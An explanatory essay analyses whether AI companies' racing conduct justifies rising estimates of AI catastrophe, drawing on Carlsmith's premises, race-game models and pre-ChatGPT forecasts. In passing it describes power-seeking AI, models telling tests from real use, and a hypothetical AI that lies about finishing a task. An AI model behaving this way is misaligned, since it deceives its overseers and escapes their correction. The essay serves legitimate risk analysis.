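# The AI race and developers' conduct as reasons for greater pessimism about AI risk after 2022

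## How the behavior of AI companies enters an estimate of catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity or permanently take control of its future, and many of them have estimated the probability. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, several people who had worked on the problem for years raised their estimates, citing the behavior of AI companies as well as the growing abilities of AI systems. Whether the companies' behavior justifies a higher estimate depends on what goes into the estimate.

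A catastrophe estimate, which people in the field often call p(doom), is a person's stated probability that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. There are no past cases from which to measure a frequency, and according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, there is no standard method for making an estimate. Each person settles on a number after judging how soon powerful AI will come, how hard it will be to control and how well institutions will cope.

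*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) lists guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe that range from 0% (Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI) through about 50% (Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer) to almost 100% (Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the danger since the 2000s). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports median answers from AI researchers of 5% or 10%, depending on which of three wordings of the question was used.

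Estimates differ partly because people are answering different questions. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives a probability for the years up to 2070, while *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne 2026) asks about survival over thousands of years. If AI systems held political power but left people fairly free in their private lives, the second paper wouldn't count it as a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith's main worry is a permanent loss of human power. A gap between two people's estimates may therefore mean very little, but a change in one person's estimate is easier to interpret, provided the question stayed the same.

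### Four steps to a disaster

For AI to cause a catastrophe through loss of control, several things have to go wrong together:

1. Someone builds AI powerful enough to be dangerous.
2. That AI is misaligned.
3. Nobody finds the fault and corrects it in time.
4. Nobody stops the system's deployment, meaning its move out of the laboratory and into a position where it can affect the world.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, possibly while appearing perfectly helpful. "Powerful enough" usually refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people. Definitions vary slightly, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the standard at the level of the most competent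 humans. The systems closest to AGI at any given time are frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable when they are made.

Carlsmith, who wrote the 2021 analysis at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, uses a finer version of this breakdown with six premises. The probability of each premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Main step |
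|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands how power works | 65% | Building |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Building |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than versions that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Misalignment |
| Some deployed systems do seek power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Deployment |
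| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Failure to correct |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Definition of disaster |

These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith puts deployment before correction because he means correction after release, when people notice a system misbehaving and try to bring it under control. Developers can also catch faults earlier, in testing.

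Carlsmith's 5% is a rough estimate. Low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. Splitting a forecast into many premises can also make the total too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. By May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT, Carlsmith's own estimate had already risen above 10%, so not all of the rise in pessimism can be attributed to what came afterwards.

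Cappelen and colleagues make the same kind of calculation but start from how humanity might survive. They describe four layers of protection: scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, humanity bans the research, powerful AI has goals that don't lead it to destroy us, or people can reliably detect and disable the systems that would. Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. If each layer has an even chance of holding once the earlier ones have failed, they calculate a 6.25% chance of destruction. If each layer's chance of holding is 10%, the total risk is about 66%, and if it is 90%, the risk is one in ten thousand, so modest disagreements about each layer can produce huge disagreements about the total.

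### Where the companies come in

News about capabilities mainly affects the estimate for the first step. A surprisingly capable new model is evidence that dangerous AI is feasible and perhaps close, but it is much weaker evidence about what a company will do when its engineers find something wrong with a model due to launch next month.

The last two steps consist largely of decisions like that one. Carlsmith draws a comparison with airplanes. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we'd expect people not to fly, rather than to die in crashes all the time. Similarly, even if alignment turns out to be very hard, someone still has to choose to deploy the unsafe system. The motives that might tempt them, according to Carlsmith, include profit, prestige, and the wish to keep up with a competitor or to stop somebody else from deploying first. Legal liability, damage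 to reputation and concern for other people, including their own families, are reasons not to deploy.

Developer conduct is what AI companies choose to do, as distinct from what their systems can do. It includes releasing, testing, delaying, promising and lobbying. It matters more because few rules constrain it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage the risks of general-purpose AI were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. Where these efforts are voluntary, the company mostly decides how long to test a model and which results should block its release.

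Race dynamics occur when rivalry leads developers to move faster, or spend less on safety, than each would choose without rivals. Coordination means that developers limit speed or risk together, through agreement, shared norms or law. Cappelen and colleagues think a ban on dangerous research would be hard to achieve, largely because it requires coordination during a race. A developer that succeeds collects most of the reward while everyone shares the risk, and a developer that stops alone leaves its rivals free to continue.

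Someone who comes to expect more recklessness from companies than Carlsmith's figures allow for might raise the deployment premise from 65% to 80% and the premise about failed correction from 40% to 60%. (The higher numbers are invented for this example.) If they leave the other premises unchanged, their total estimate rises from about 5% to about 9.5%, even though their view of the technology is the same. One piece of bad news can easily shift both premises, since a company in a hurry will probably test less and release sooner.

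But even if both premises became certain, the total would stay just under 20%, because the first three premises would still have to come true. Someone who starts from Carlsmith's numbers and ends up at 50% must also have changed their mind about the technology. Companies' conduct could account for a jump that large only for someone who had always thought dangerous, misaligned AI was likely and had been counting on companies to behave well.

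The division between capabilities and conduct isn't clean. Growiec and Prettner argue that racing leaves less time for alignment research, which makes the second step more likely as well. Capabilities also affect the third step. Carlsmith warned that more capable systems would be better at anticipating which behavior gets caught, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which makes faults harder to find before release. Still, "mainly" seems right, because although the technology partly determines how well a test works, it doesn't determine whether anyone runs the test and waits for the result.

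The philosopher Toby Ord has weighed developers' conduct against favorable evidence about the technology itself. In the 2020 book *The Precipice*, Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI this century at about one in ten. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Ord wasn't sure whether the figure should now be higher or lower. One reason to lower it was that systems that learn from human writing pick up a good deal about human values and don't act as independent agents by default. Ord stressed that this was luck, since developers built systems this way because it was easiest, not for the sake of safety. The reasons to raise it were the race between developers and evidence that they would cut corners to win.

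### The companies

Five companies matter most here, and two of them were technology giants long before the current AI wave. Bill Gates and Paul Allen founded Microsoft in 1975 to put a computer on every desk and in every home. Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998 to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible, and the company grew rich by selling advertising alongside its search results.

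Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence and use it to solve other problems. Google bought it in 2014. The company says its purpose is to make sure AI benefits everyone and helps with humanity's biggest challenges.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to make money for investors. In 2019 it added a profit-making arm and took a billion-dollar investment from Microsoft. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI had written that it was worried about "late-stage AGI development becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025).

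Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Its stated purpose was to research how to make AI systems reliable, understandable and steerable, and it said from the start that it would build its own large models to study them.

OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are safety-focused developers, meaning that their founders set them up, or publicly defend their existence, out of concern about the dangers of AI. The term describes a stated motive, not how a company behaves once it has a product to sell and competitors to worry about.

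### When the bad news is already in the estimate

Suppose a friend is twenty minutes late to meet you at a restaurant, and you begin to wonder whether there has been an accident. If this friend is always on time, the worry is reasonable, because an accident would almost certainly make them late and hardly anything else does. If the friend is late for everything, you would expect them to be late whether or not there had been an accident, so their lateness probably isn't a reason to worry.

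An update is a change in a probability estimate in response to evidence. Its size depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the example, the ratio is large when the punctual friend is late and close to one when the unpunctual friend is. A ratio of exactly one gives you no reason to change your estimate. The unpunctual friend's lateness was "priced in", a phrase from financial markets meaning that you already expected it and your estimate already reflected it. A two-hour delay would make the ratio larger, because even this friend is rarely that late.

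Suppose the hypothesis is that AI ends in catastrophe, and the observation is that AI companies are racing each other. Should seeing a race make someone more pessimistic if they already expected one?

The existence of a race should barely change the risk estimates of people who already expected one, though a race that was faster or more careless than they expected could. Someone who had been relying on a handful of safety-focused developers to hold back together has more reason to update on the same events.

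A single probability of catastrophe doesn't show how much recklessness by AI developers a forecaster had already allowed for. Using made-up inputs, Growiec and Prettner get roughly 20% both from even odds at every stage of their model and from a scenario in which transformative AI is certain to arrive but will probably stay under human control. Two people who both say 20% may have allowed for very different amounts of recklessness, and the only way to find out is to look at what they wrote beforehand. Treating the AI race as a reason for greater pessimism also assumes that racing makes developers less careful, which not everyone accepts.

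## Why competition might lower safety, and why it might not

Testing an AI system takes time and money that its developer could spend on getting ahead, which raises the worry that rivals will skimp on safety. Researchers modeled this worry mathematically years before ChatGPT, and their models make it easier to see when it holds.

### A race in which caution costs speed

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so taking more precautions lowers its score. The team with the highest score wins.

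The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works. If a team wins with a safety of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, while a disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If the winner succeeds, each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who builds the AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

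Suppose there are only two teams, and both know exactly how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by D and has chosen a safety level of s. To overtake, the follower must set its own safety slightly below s − D. It has two options:

- If it stays back, the leader's AI works with probability s, and the follower then gets 1 − e. The expected payoff is s(1 − e).
- If it overtakes, it wins with a safety just under s − D, so its expected payoff is almost s − D.

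The follower does at least as well by staying back when s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. So if the leader takes precautions beyond D/e, the follower will try to overtake.

If the lead is 0.2, the enmity is 0.5 and the leader starts with complete safety, the follower would get 0.5 by staying back and nearly 0.8 by overtaking. It therefore cuts its safety to just under 0.8. The leader can regain first place by cutting its own safety slightly, the follower cuts again, and so on. The cutting ends when the leader's safety reaches 0.4, because both options are then worth 0.2 to the follower. The chance of disaster is then 60%. With the same lead and an enmity of 0.25, the leader's safety falls only to 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader gives up no safety.

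The size of the lead matters just as much. If the teams are exactly level, D is zero, and any enmity reduces safety to zero. A developer with a comfortable lead can be careful without losing the race.

### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A large µ means that teams usually differ a lot in capability, so cutting corners rarely changes who wins. The risk also depends on what the teams know. At µ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

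| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Extra teams increase the risk here. When every team's capability is public, having more teams makes it more likely that the top two are close in capability. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time, so it usually avoids the consequences of its own carelessness.

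Adding teams can lower the risk, however, if each team knows only its own capability. Weak teams are then the ones that take risks, and a weak team rarely wins in a large field. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is about 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Making capabilities public can also lower the risk. At µ = 0.5 and e = 0.5, two teams run a 67% risk if capabilities are public and a 78% risk if each knows only its own.

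The finding that information is dangerous depends on how the race is modelled. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) pointed out that even a tiny advantage guarantees victory in the 2013 model. When they added luck to the race, public information often made it safer than private information did, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less fiercely. They also allowed for disasters caused by the losers' systems. This makes races more dangerous, because losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners and every team is tempted to leave the safety work to others.

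The finding about the number of teams has held up better. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources toward speed and makes a catastrophe more likely.

Still, the theory was underdeveloped when ChatGPT came out. According to *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), a draft from that month about races between states, nobody had adequately studied when a race to the bottom is mild and when it is severe. So anyone who expected a dangerous race in 2022 had a plausible mechanism but no good estimate of how large its effect would be.

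### What helps rivals to cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who were all at OpenAI, wrote in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies in other industries make safe products because customers avoid dangerous ones, courts award damages and regulators set rules. They thought these pressures were weaker for AI. A buyer can't easily judge the safety of a complex model, and the people it harms may not be customers, just as faulty brakes can injure a pedestrian. They believed many AI companies would like to be more careful, but each has to worry about being the only careful one. This is a collective action problem, in which everybody would do better if all cooperated, but each is tempted not to.

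They identified five factors that make cooperation more likely. Imagine two companies that each promise three months of outside testing before releasing a new model (the details are invented):

- High trust: each company expects the other to keep its promise, perhaps because both have delayed launches before when tests went badly.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both keep the promise. Hospitals might start buying AI systems once thorough testing is normal.
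- Low exposure: a company that keeps the promise while its rival breaks it doesn't lose much. Its customers might have signed two-year contracts.
- Low advantage: breaking the promise brings little gain, for instance because the biggest buyers refuse untested models.
- Shared downside: both suffer badly if both break the promise. One serious accident might lead a government to ban the whole product.

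Askell and colleagues were describing pessimistic scenarios, in which being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but they accepted that it might not. A later entrant can build on the leader's research and has better information about the market. The race may also have no finishing line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead. A company far in front has less reason to give up safety for speed. They also warned that treating companies as driven only by profit "can be self-fulfilling."

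Later work supports the emphasis on trust. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until they decide to stop for good. Each would stop if it knew the other would, but each suspects that its rival may be the kind of firm that never stops, and each learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. When trust is low, both race until there is a disaster. At medium trust, they might stop immediately or race forever, and at high trust two rational firms are unlikely to race forever. Shortening the delay can make things worse at medium trust, because each firm is then tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

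People's choices in a laboratory game fit this picture. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A taste for risk alone didn't explain the unsafe choices. Participants also reacted to their opponents, feared falling behind and tended to stick with their initial choices. But an unsafe choice risked a setback only for the person who made it, so the game is weak evidence of how people would act if one mistake could ruin everyone.

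### A disaster ruins the winner too

A company that destroys the world can't benefit from winning the AI race, so perhaps no company would enter such a race. Toby Ord, whose estimate of AI risk appeared earlier, makes a similar argument in an unpublished note, *AI races*. According to a machine-written abstract in an online catalog, he concludes that companies are unlikely to end up with very low levels of safety, because all of them have better options. For example, they could draw lots to decide who drops out, or enforce an agreement on one part of the work, such as publishing safety research.

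Armstrong and colleagues had already assumed that a disaster leaves the winner with nothing, and the teams in their model race anyway. But both teams could gain a lot from a deal. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the race gives the leader an expected payoff of 0.4 and the follower 0.2. If they instead toss a coin to decide who builds the AI alone with complete safety, each team has an even chance of getting 1 or 0.5, for an expected payoff of 0.75. Even at an enmity of 1, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each team, while the race is worth 0.2 to the leader and nothing to the follower.

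The deal needs somebody to enforce it, because the team that loses the toss has a reason to break it. The loser gets 0.5 by keeping its word, but by sneaking back into the race it could get nearly 0.8 if it is the weaker team, or 1 if it is the stronger. Ord's argument is convincing about what rivals should want, but less convincing about whether they can get it.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that when the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that if other firms are racing, a catastrophe may hit a company whether or not it joins them, so it may as well try to win. But in the same model, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly, its competitors should slow down as well, and all of them can end up better off.

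Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, illustrates how much companies could lose by acting separately. In the paper's model, three companies compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them wipes out what all three have at stake, so each considers only its own share of the danger it creates. When they race, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If they followed a common rule chosen only to maximize their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the risk would fall to about 4%.

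The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a scenario, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that companies would choose the assumed racing speed. The model therefore isn't evidence of whether real companies will race. It does show that even purely selfish companies could have good reason to want a common rule. Restraint by one company achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partly.

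### Whether racing pays at all

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) questioned whether companies have a strong incentive to race. If a kind of AI would probably ruin its makers, nobody has a strong economic incentive to build it, though someone might still build it by mistake. Almost nobody eats sand, for example, and we don't need a treaty to prevent it. Societies have also held back technologies that probably are valuable, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, out of concern about safety or ethics.

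In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace added that a country can at least win an ordinary arms race, but the AI itself may win an AI race. The essay compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach them by walking carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint anyway and be less careful. Whether sprinting makes sense depends on how much safer a slower pace is, how bad it is to come second, and how much an extra runner weakens the ice. Leonard Dung and a co-author argue similarly in *Against racing to AGI* that supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate the private benefits and neglect the alternatives.

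A small example shows how much turns on the level of danger. It borrows some assumptions from a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*: winning is as good as losing is bad, and two racers are equally likely to win. Say that winning is worth 1, losing −1, mutual restraint 0, and losing control of the AI −10 for both sides. A developer that races alone is sure to finish first. (The values are invented.)

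| Chance of losing control if one side races | Chance if both race | Best reply to a restrained rival | Best reply to a racing rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | Race | Race |
| 10% | 10% | Hold back | Race |
| 10% | 25% | Hold back | Hold back |

At a 5% risk, racing alone is worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, which beats mutual restraint. Each side therefore races regardless of what the other does, and both end up with a payoff of −0.5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the usual model of an arms race.

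If the risk is 10%, racing alone is worth −0.1. Neither side wants to race unless the other does, so each mainly needs reassurance that the other won't. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. If a second racer raises the risk to 25%, joining the race is worth −2.5 and staying out is worth −1.9. Racing is then a mistake even when the rival is already racing, as in Grace's thin ice analogy.

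Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern in a game where two firms can change speed at any moment. Each firm has a top speed of 1, and safety research advances at a steady speed g. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster from racing is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace. Between that cutoff and (1 − g)α, they may settle into either racing or a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − g)α, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer stable. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

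In the low-danger case, the firms face no dilemma, because both earn more when they both race than when they both go slowly. An enforceable agreement to go slowly wouldn't help, since neither firm would want to sign it. This case is more worrying than it sounds, because the firms count a disaster only as lost profit, while everyone else could lose far more.

When the danger is in the middle range, secrecy can undermine a safe pace, because a firm that hides new capabilities for long enough can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, knowing a rival's capability usually increased the risk, but teams in that model had no way to punish a broken promise. Openness makes restraint possible once firms can watch each other and react.

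### The assumptions that decide the matter

Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, disputes the assumption made so far that caution slows a developer down. Rinehart argues that the pressure to release new models has also given companies powerful incentives to build better alignment tools. If so, some kinds of safety should raise a team's score instead of lowering it. That seems plausible for faults that customers run into every day, but less so for a rare and catastrophic fault, which buyers can't check for and may not see until it causes harm.

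If caution does slow development, and being first is valuable, whether developers race depends on how dangerous they think their systems are and whether they can make promises that others can check and enforce. Their estimate of the risk matters more than the actual risk. Two companies that put the risk at 5% will race, even if it is really 25% and racing is against their interests.

Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes this distinction by imagining rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that an enemy will get the treasure inside first. The horses may be full of soldiers, and the other cities' haste is not evidence that haste is wise.

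Why companies race may not matter much for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, since a company that races by mistake can do as much damage as one that has judged its interests correctly. The reason matters more for whether anyone can stop them. Better evidence of danger might be enough to stop companies that have misjudged their interests. Stopping companies in a prisoner's dilemma requires an enforced agreement, and stopping companies that profit from risks to everyone else requires laws that make them pay for those risks.

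## What was forecast about coordination before ChatGPT

People remember their old expectations poorly, so their memories are an unreliable guide to whether the race after ChatGPT surprised them. But several people who worked on AI risk recorded their views before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022.

Some people expressed those views as numbers. Others worked out what would happen if companies raced, without predicting that they would. One person wrote a story about the years ahead, and a large group of researchers signed a statement about how developers ought to behave. Most of these people were thinking about AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, so the hasty launch of an early chatbot doesn't directly prove them right or wrong.

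### One careful laboratory

The oldest of these expectations, that AI developers could avoid a race, was closer to a wish. According to the blogger Scott Alexander, this was the main aim of people working on alignment in the early 2010s. DeepMind was the first big AI company, so the plan was to let it work slowly, get everything right and avoid hype. Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015, which in Alexander's view ended the plan.

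Alexander wrote this in early 2023, in the Astral Codex Ten essay *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, which was sharply critical of OpenAI. It is a recollection from after ChatGPT, so we can't learn from it how many people shared the hope or how likely they thought it was to come true.

The hope was reasonable. In the 2013 race model, a team with a big enough lead gives up no safety, and extra teams usually make a disaster more likely. A single careful laboratory also wouldn't have needed an agreement with anyone. But the plan could work only as long as nobody else with enough money wanted to build AGI. Anyone whose optimism depended on this plan should have become more pessimistic in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

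Once there were several serious developers, avoiding a race meant getting them to cooperate. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California that produced a list of 23 principles for AI. Under the principle on race avoidance, teams developing AI should cooperate actively to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. People from several leading AI laboratories signed the list.

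The principle applies to AI systems in general, so it covers chatbots as well as AGI. But it doesn't define corner-cutting or make anyone responsible for checking for it. It is also hard to know what the signers expected, since a person might sign because they trusted the other teams or because they already saw a race coming. OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which promises to stop competing under certain conditions, is ambiguous in the same way.

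### Why Rohin Shah expected caution

In August 2019 the research group AI Impacts interviewed Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, for *Conversation with Rohin Shah*. He estimated a roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause human extinction, even if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing more to prevent it. He gave the number reluctantly because it seemed too confident for something nobody can predict. The estimate covers only the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own against humanity, not other ways AI could lead to disaster.

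Shah's main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in small ways before they could fail catastrophically, and developers would learn from the small failures. He gave the example of fairness. Once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept using the unfair systems in the meantime. Shah thought this was right because the benefits outweighed the harm, but the continued use makes me wary of taking much comfort from the example.

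Asked whether competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures, Shah said this seemed "somewhat untrue" to him. He argued that an AI catastrophe would destroy the developer too, whereas nuclear weapons, to which AI is often compared, benefit a country by enabling it to destroy its enemy. He was a little worried about a case in which the United States and China both believed that whoever reached AGI first would win everything. But he thought both sides would still take far fewer risks than people feared, because extinction would be worse than losing. He also doubted that the race would have a finishing line. He expected whoever was ahead to have somewhat more power while their rivals kept improving.

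About five months later, Rohin Shah restated the argument in his newsletter on alignment research. Racing slightly faster gives a developer slightly more control over the future but also makes extinction slightly more likely. Shah thought the extra control wasn't worth the extra risk for any developer, whatever the others did, so he expected all of them to choose caution.

To illustrate when the trade is bad, suppose racing raises a developer's chance of finishing first from 50% to 60%, and the developer values winning at 1 and extinction at 0.

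| What a rival's win is worth to the developer | Risk of extinction as the developer sees it | Value of caution | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10%, or 12% if it races | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| 0.5 | 10%, or 12% if it races | 0.675 | 0.704 |
| 0.9 | 1%, or 1.2% if it races | 0.941 | 0.948 |

With the first set of numbers, Shah is right and the developer should hold back. With the second, winning matters too much to the developer for it to hold back, and with the third, it thinks the danger is too small. Shah recognized both problems, saying he would worry more if racing a little harder could bring a decisive advantage, or if AI really was dangerous but not everyone agreed about that by the time it was powerful.

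So his prediction of caution applied to developers who could see that their systems might kill them. It had little bearing on how a company would sell a chatbot that hardly anyone considered deadly. It also depended on developers having time to notice mistakes. According to AI Impacts, he put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, though with very little confidence.

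Soon after the newsletter came out, and long before ChatGPT, Shah said he had become less hopeful about overcoming race dynamics, mostly because of conversations with researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and at GovAI, which studies AI governance. He wasn't sure how much to change his mind, and he was still broadly optimistic.

### Fixing a fault or hiding it

AI Impacts interviewed four other people for the same project. Bergal (2020) concluded in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews* that much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists was about what developers do when they find a fault. Optimists expected them to correct it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where Eliezer Yudkowsky works, seemed to expect them to patch the symptom and put the system back into use.

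Suppose a company discovers that its AI system lies about having finished a task. It could train the system not to tell that particular lie, which might take a week, or it could hold the system back until researchers understand why it lies. A company in a close race would be tempted to choose the quicker fix.

Bergal suggested looking at how technology companies had dealt with software faults, especially when a proper repair would have cut into short-term profits. Bergal also noticed that much of the optimism didn't rest on technical knowledge. An economist or a sociologist might be better able than an alignment researcher to predict whether AI researchers will stop and repair a broken system.

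These interviews don't represent the views of the field as a whole, because AI Impacts sought out people who were relatively optimistic. Even so, one of them, the AI researcher Adam Gleave, said the research community seemed almost obsessed with flashy results, at the expense of careful engineering. He expected researchers to try to solve safety problems eventually, but not as far in advance as he would have liked. He thought they would put little effort into reliability until they came under strong outside or commercial pressure.

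### Christiano's uncertainty about agreements

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, worried about competition much more than Shah did. In a 2018 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, he said that competitive pressure was in some sense the only reason there was a problem, because developers couldn't go slowly when others weren't. But he added that perhaps a third of the problem would remain even without rivals, because people would still want to get richer and have better technology soon.

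Christiano was describing competition for resources as well as customers. Countries and firms with faster technological progress tend to end up with a larger share of the world's resources, even without war. A group that would rather wait can't simply develop AI at its own pace on its own land, because others may have claimed most of those resources by the time it finishes.

He also thought the first developers of powerful AI were unlikely to have a comfortable lead. He expected other people's systems to be almost as good, which would leave the leaders little room to be choosy about how they used their own. In the 2013 model this is the dangerous case, because a leader that is only slightly ahead has to give up safety to stay ahead.

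Christiano told 80,000 Hours that he was very uncertain how much each developer cared about catastrophic risk, how far each would go to avoid it, and whether they could reach agreements on safety. He did not predict that they would cut corners. He considered people's behavior the second-largest source of uncertainty about how AI would turn out, after the difficulty of the technical problem.

He doubted agreements largely because they would be hard to check. If two firms promised to build only AI that met a certain safety standard, one firm showing the other its code would prove very little, because a hidden team could be writing the real code somewhere else. The second firm would have to watch the whole development process, and by then it would know enough to copy the first firm's research.

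Christiano saw two ways around this. The firms could keep their research separate but let in monitors whom the other side trusts, and also rely on whistleblowers. The margin between showing too little and showing too much would be narrow. Alternatively, they could let the research leak and agree on how to divide the benefits. The leader would then have to be compensated for losing its advantage, or give it up willingly to make the world safer.

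Sharing is easiest when each firm believes it is behind, and hardest when each believes it is ahead. Christiano thought sharing might also work if the firms are about level and know it, since neither would lose much. In the 2013 model, by contrast, competition drives teams that are exactly level to give up all safety. A close race may therefore be the most dangerous kind but still be possible to call off if the racers can talk to each other.

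Christiano was pessimistic about any serious agreement that relied on trust alone. He thought such an agreement might be barely conceivable among Western firms, whose employees know one another and move between companies.

Despite all this, he was fairly hopeful. In August 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation. This is an expected loss rather than a probability of extinction, so it could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. He said he had made the number up, that it was less than 50%, and that it would be above 10% if AI came soon.

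Christiano was hopeful because he saw several "saving throws", a term from role-playing games for a dice roll that can rescue a character from harm. There might be no serious problem. Developers might deal with any problem as they went along, or researchers might solve it on paper in advance, which he gave at least a one-in-three chance. If all of that failed, people might decline to build AI that would destroy everything they valued. Only this last possibility depends on restraint, so he could be unsure about coordination and still expect things to go fairly well.

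The ways of averting an AI catastrophe don't fail independently. As Christiano pointed out, a society too incompetent to solve the technical problem is also more likely to fail at coordination. Multiplying the separate probabilities of failure would therefore underestimate the total risk.

Christiano also thought that people would be more willing to hold back if the evidence of danger became stronger. Most AI researchers weren't worried, and MIRI's researchers took this as a bad sign for the future because they thought the case for worrying was already strong. Christiano didn't find the case as strong, so he wasn't surprised that others were unconvinced, and he expected more of them to be persuaded if the danger proved to be real.

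By December 2021 his figure may have risen slightly. He told the podcast host Daniel Filan that alignment failure made the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. He also said that once AI systems did most of the world's work, opting out might be a very hard coordination problem, because anyone who stopped relying on them would have no comparably efficient alternative. When he imagined things going wrong, he usually pictured people not pushing back very hard.

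### A story without restraint

*What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) described the next five years one year at a time. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, wrote the most plausible version of 2022 he could, assumed it had happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and so on.

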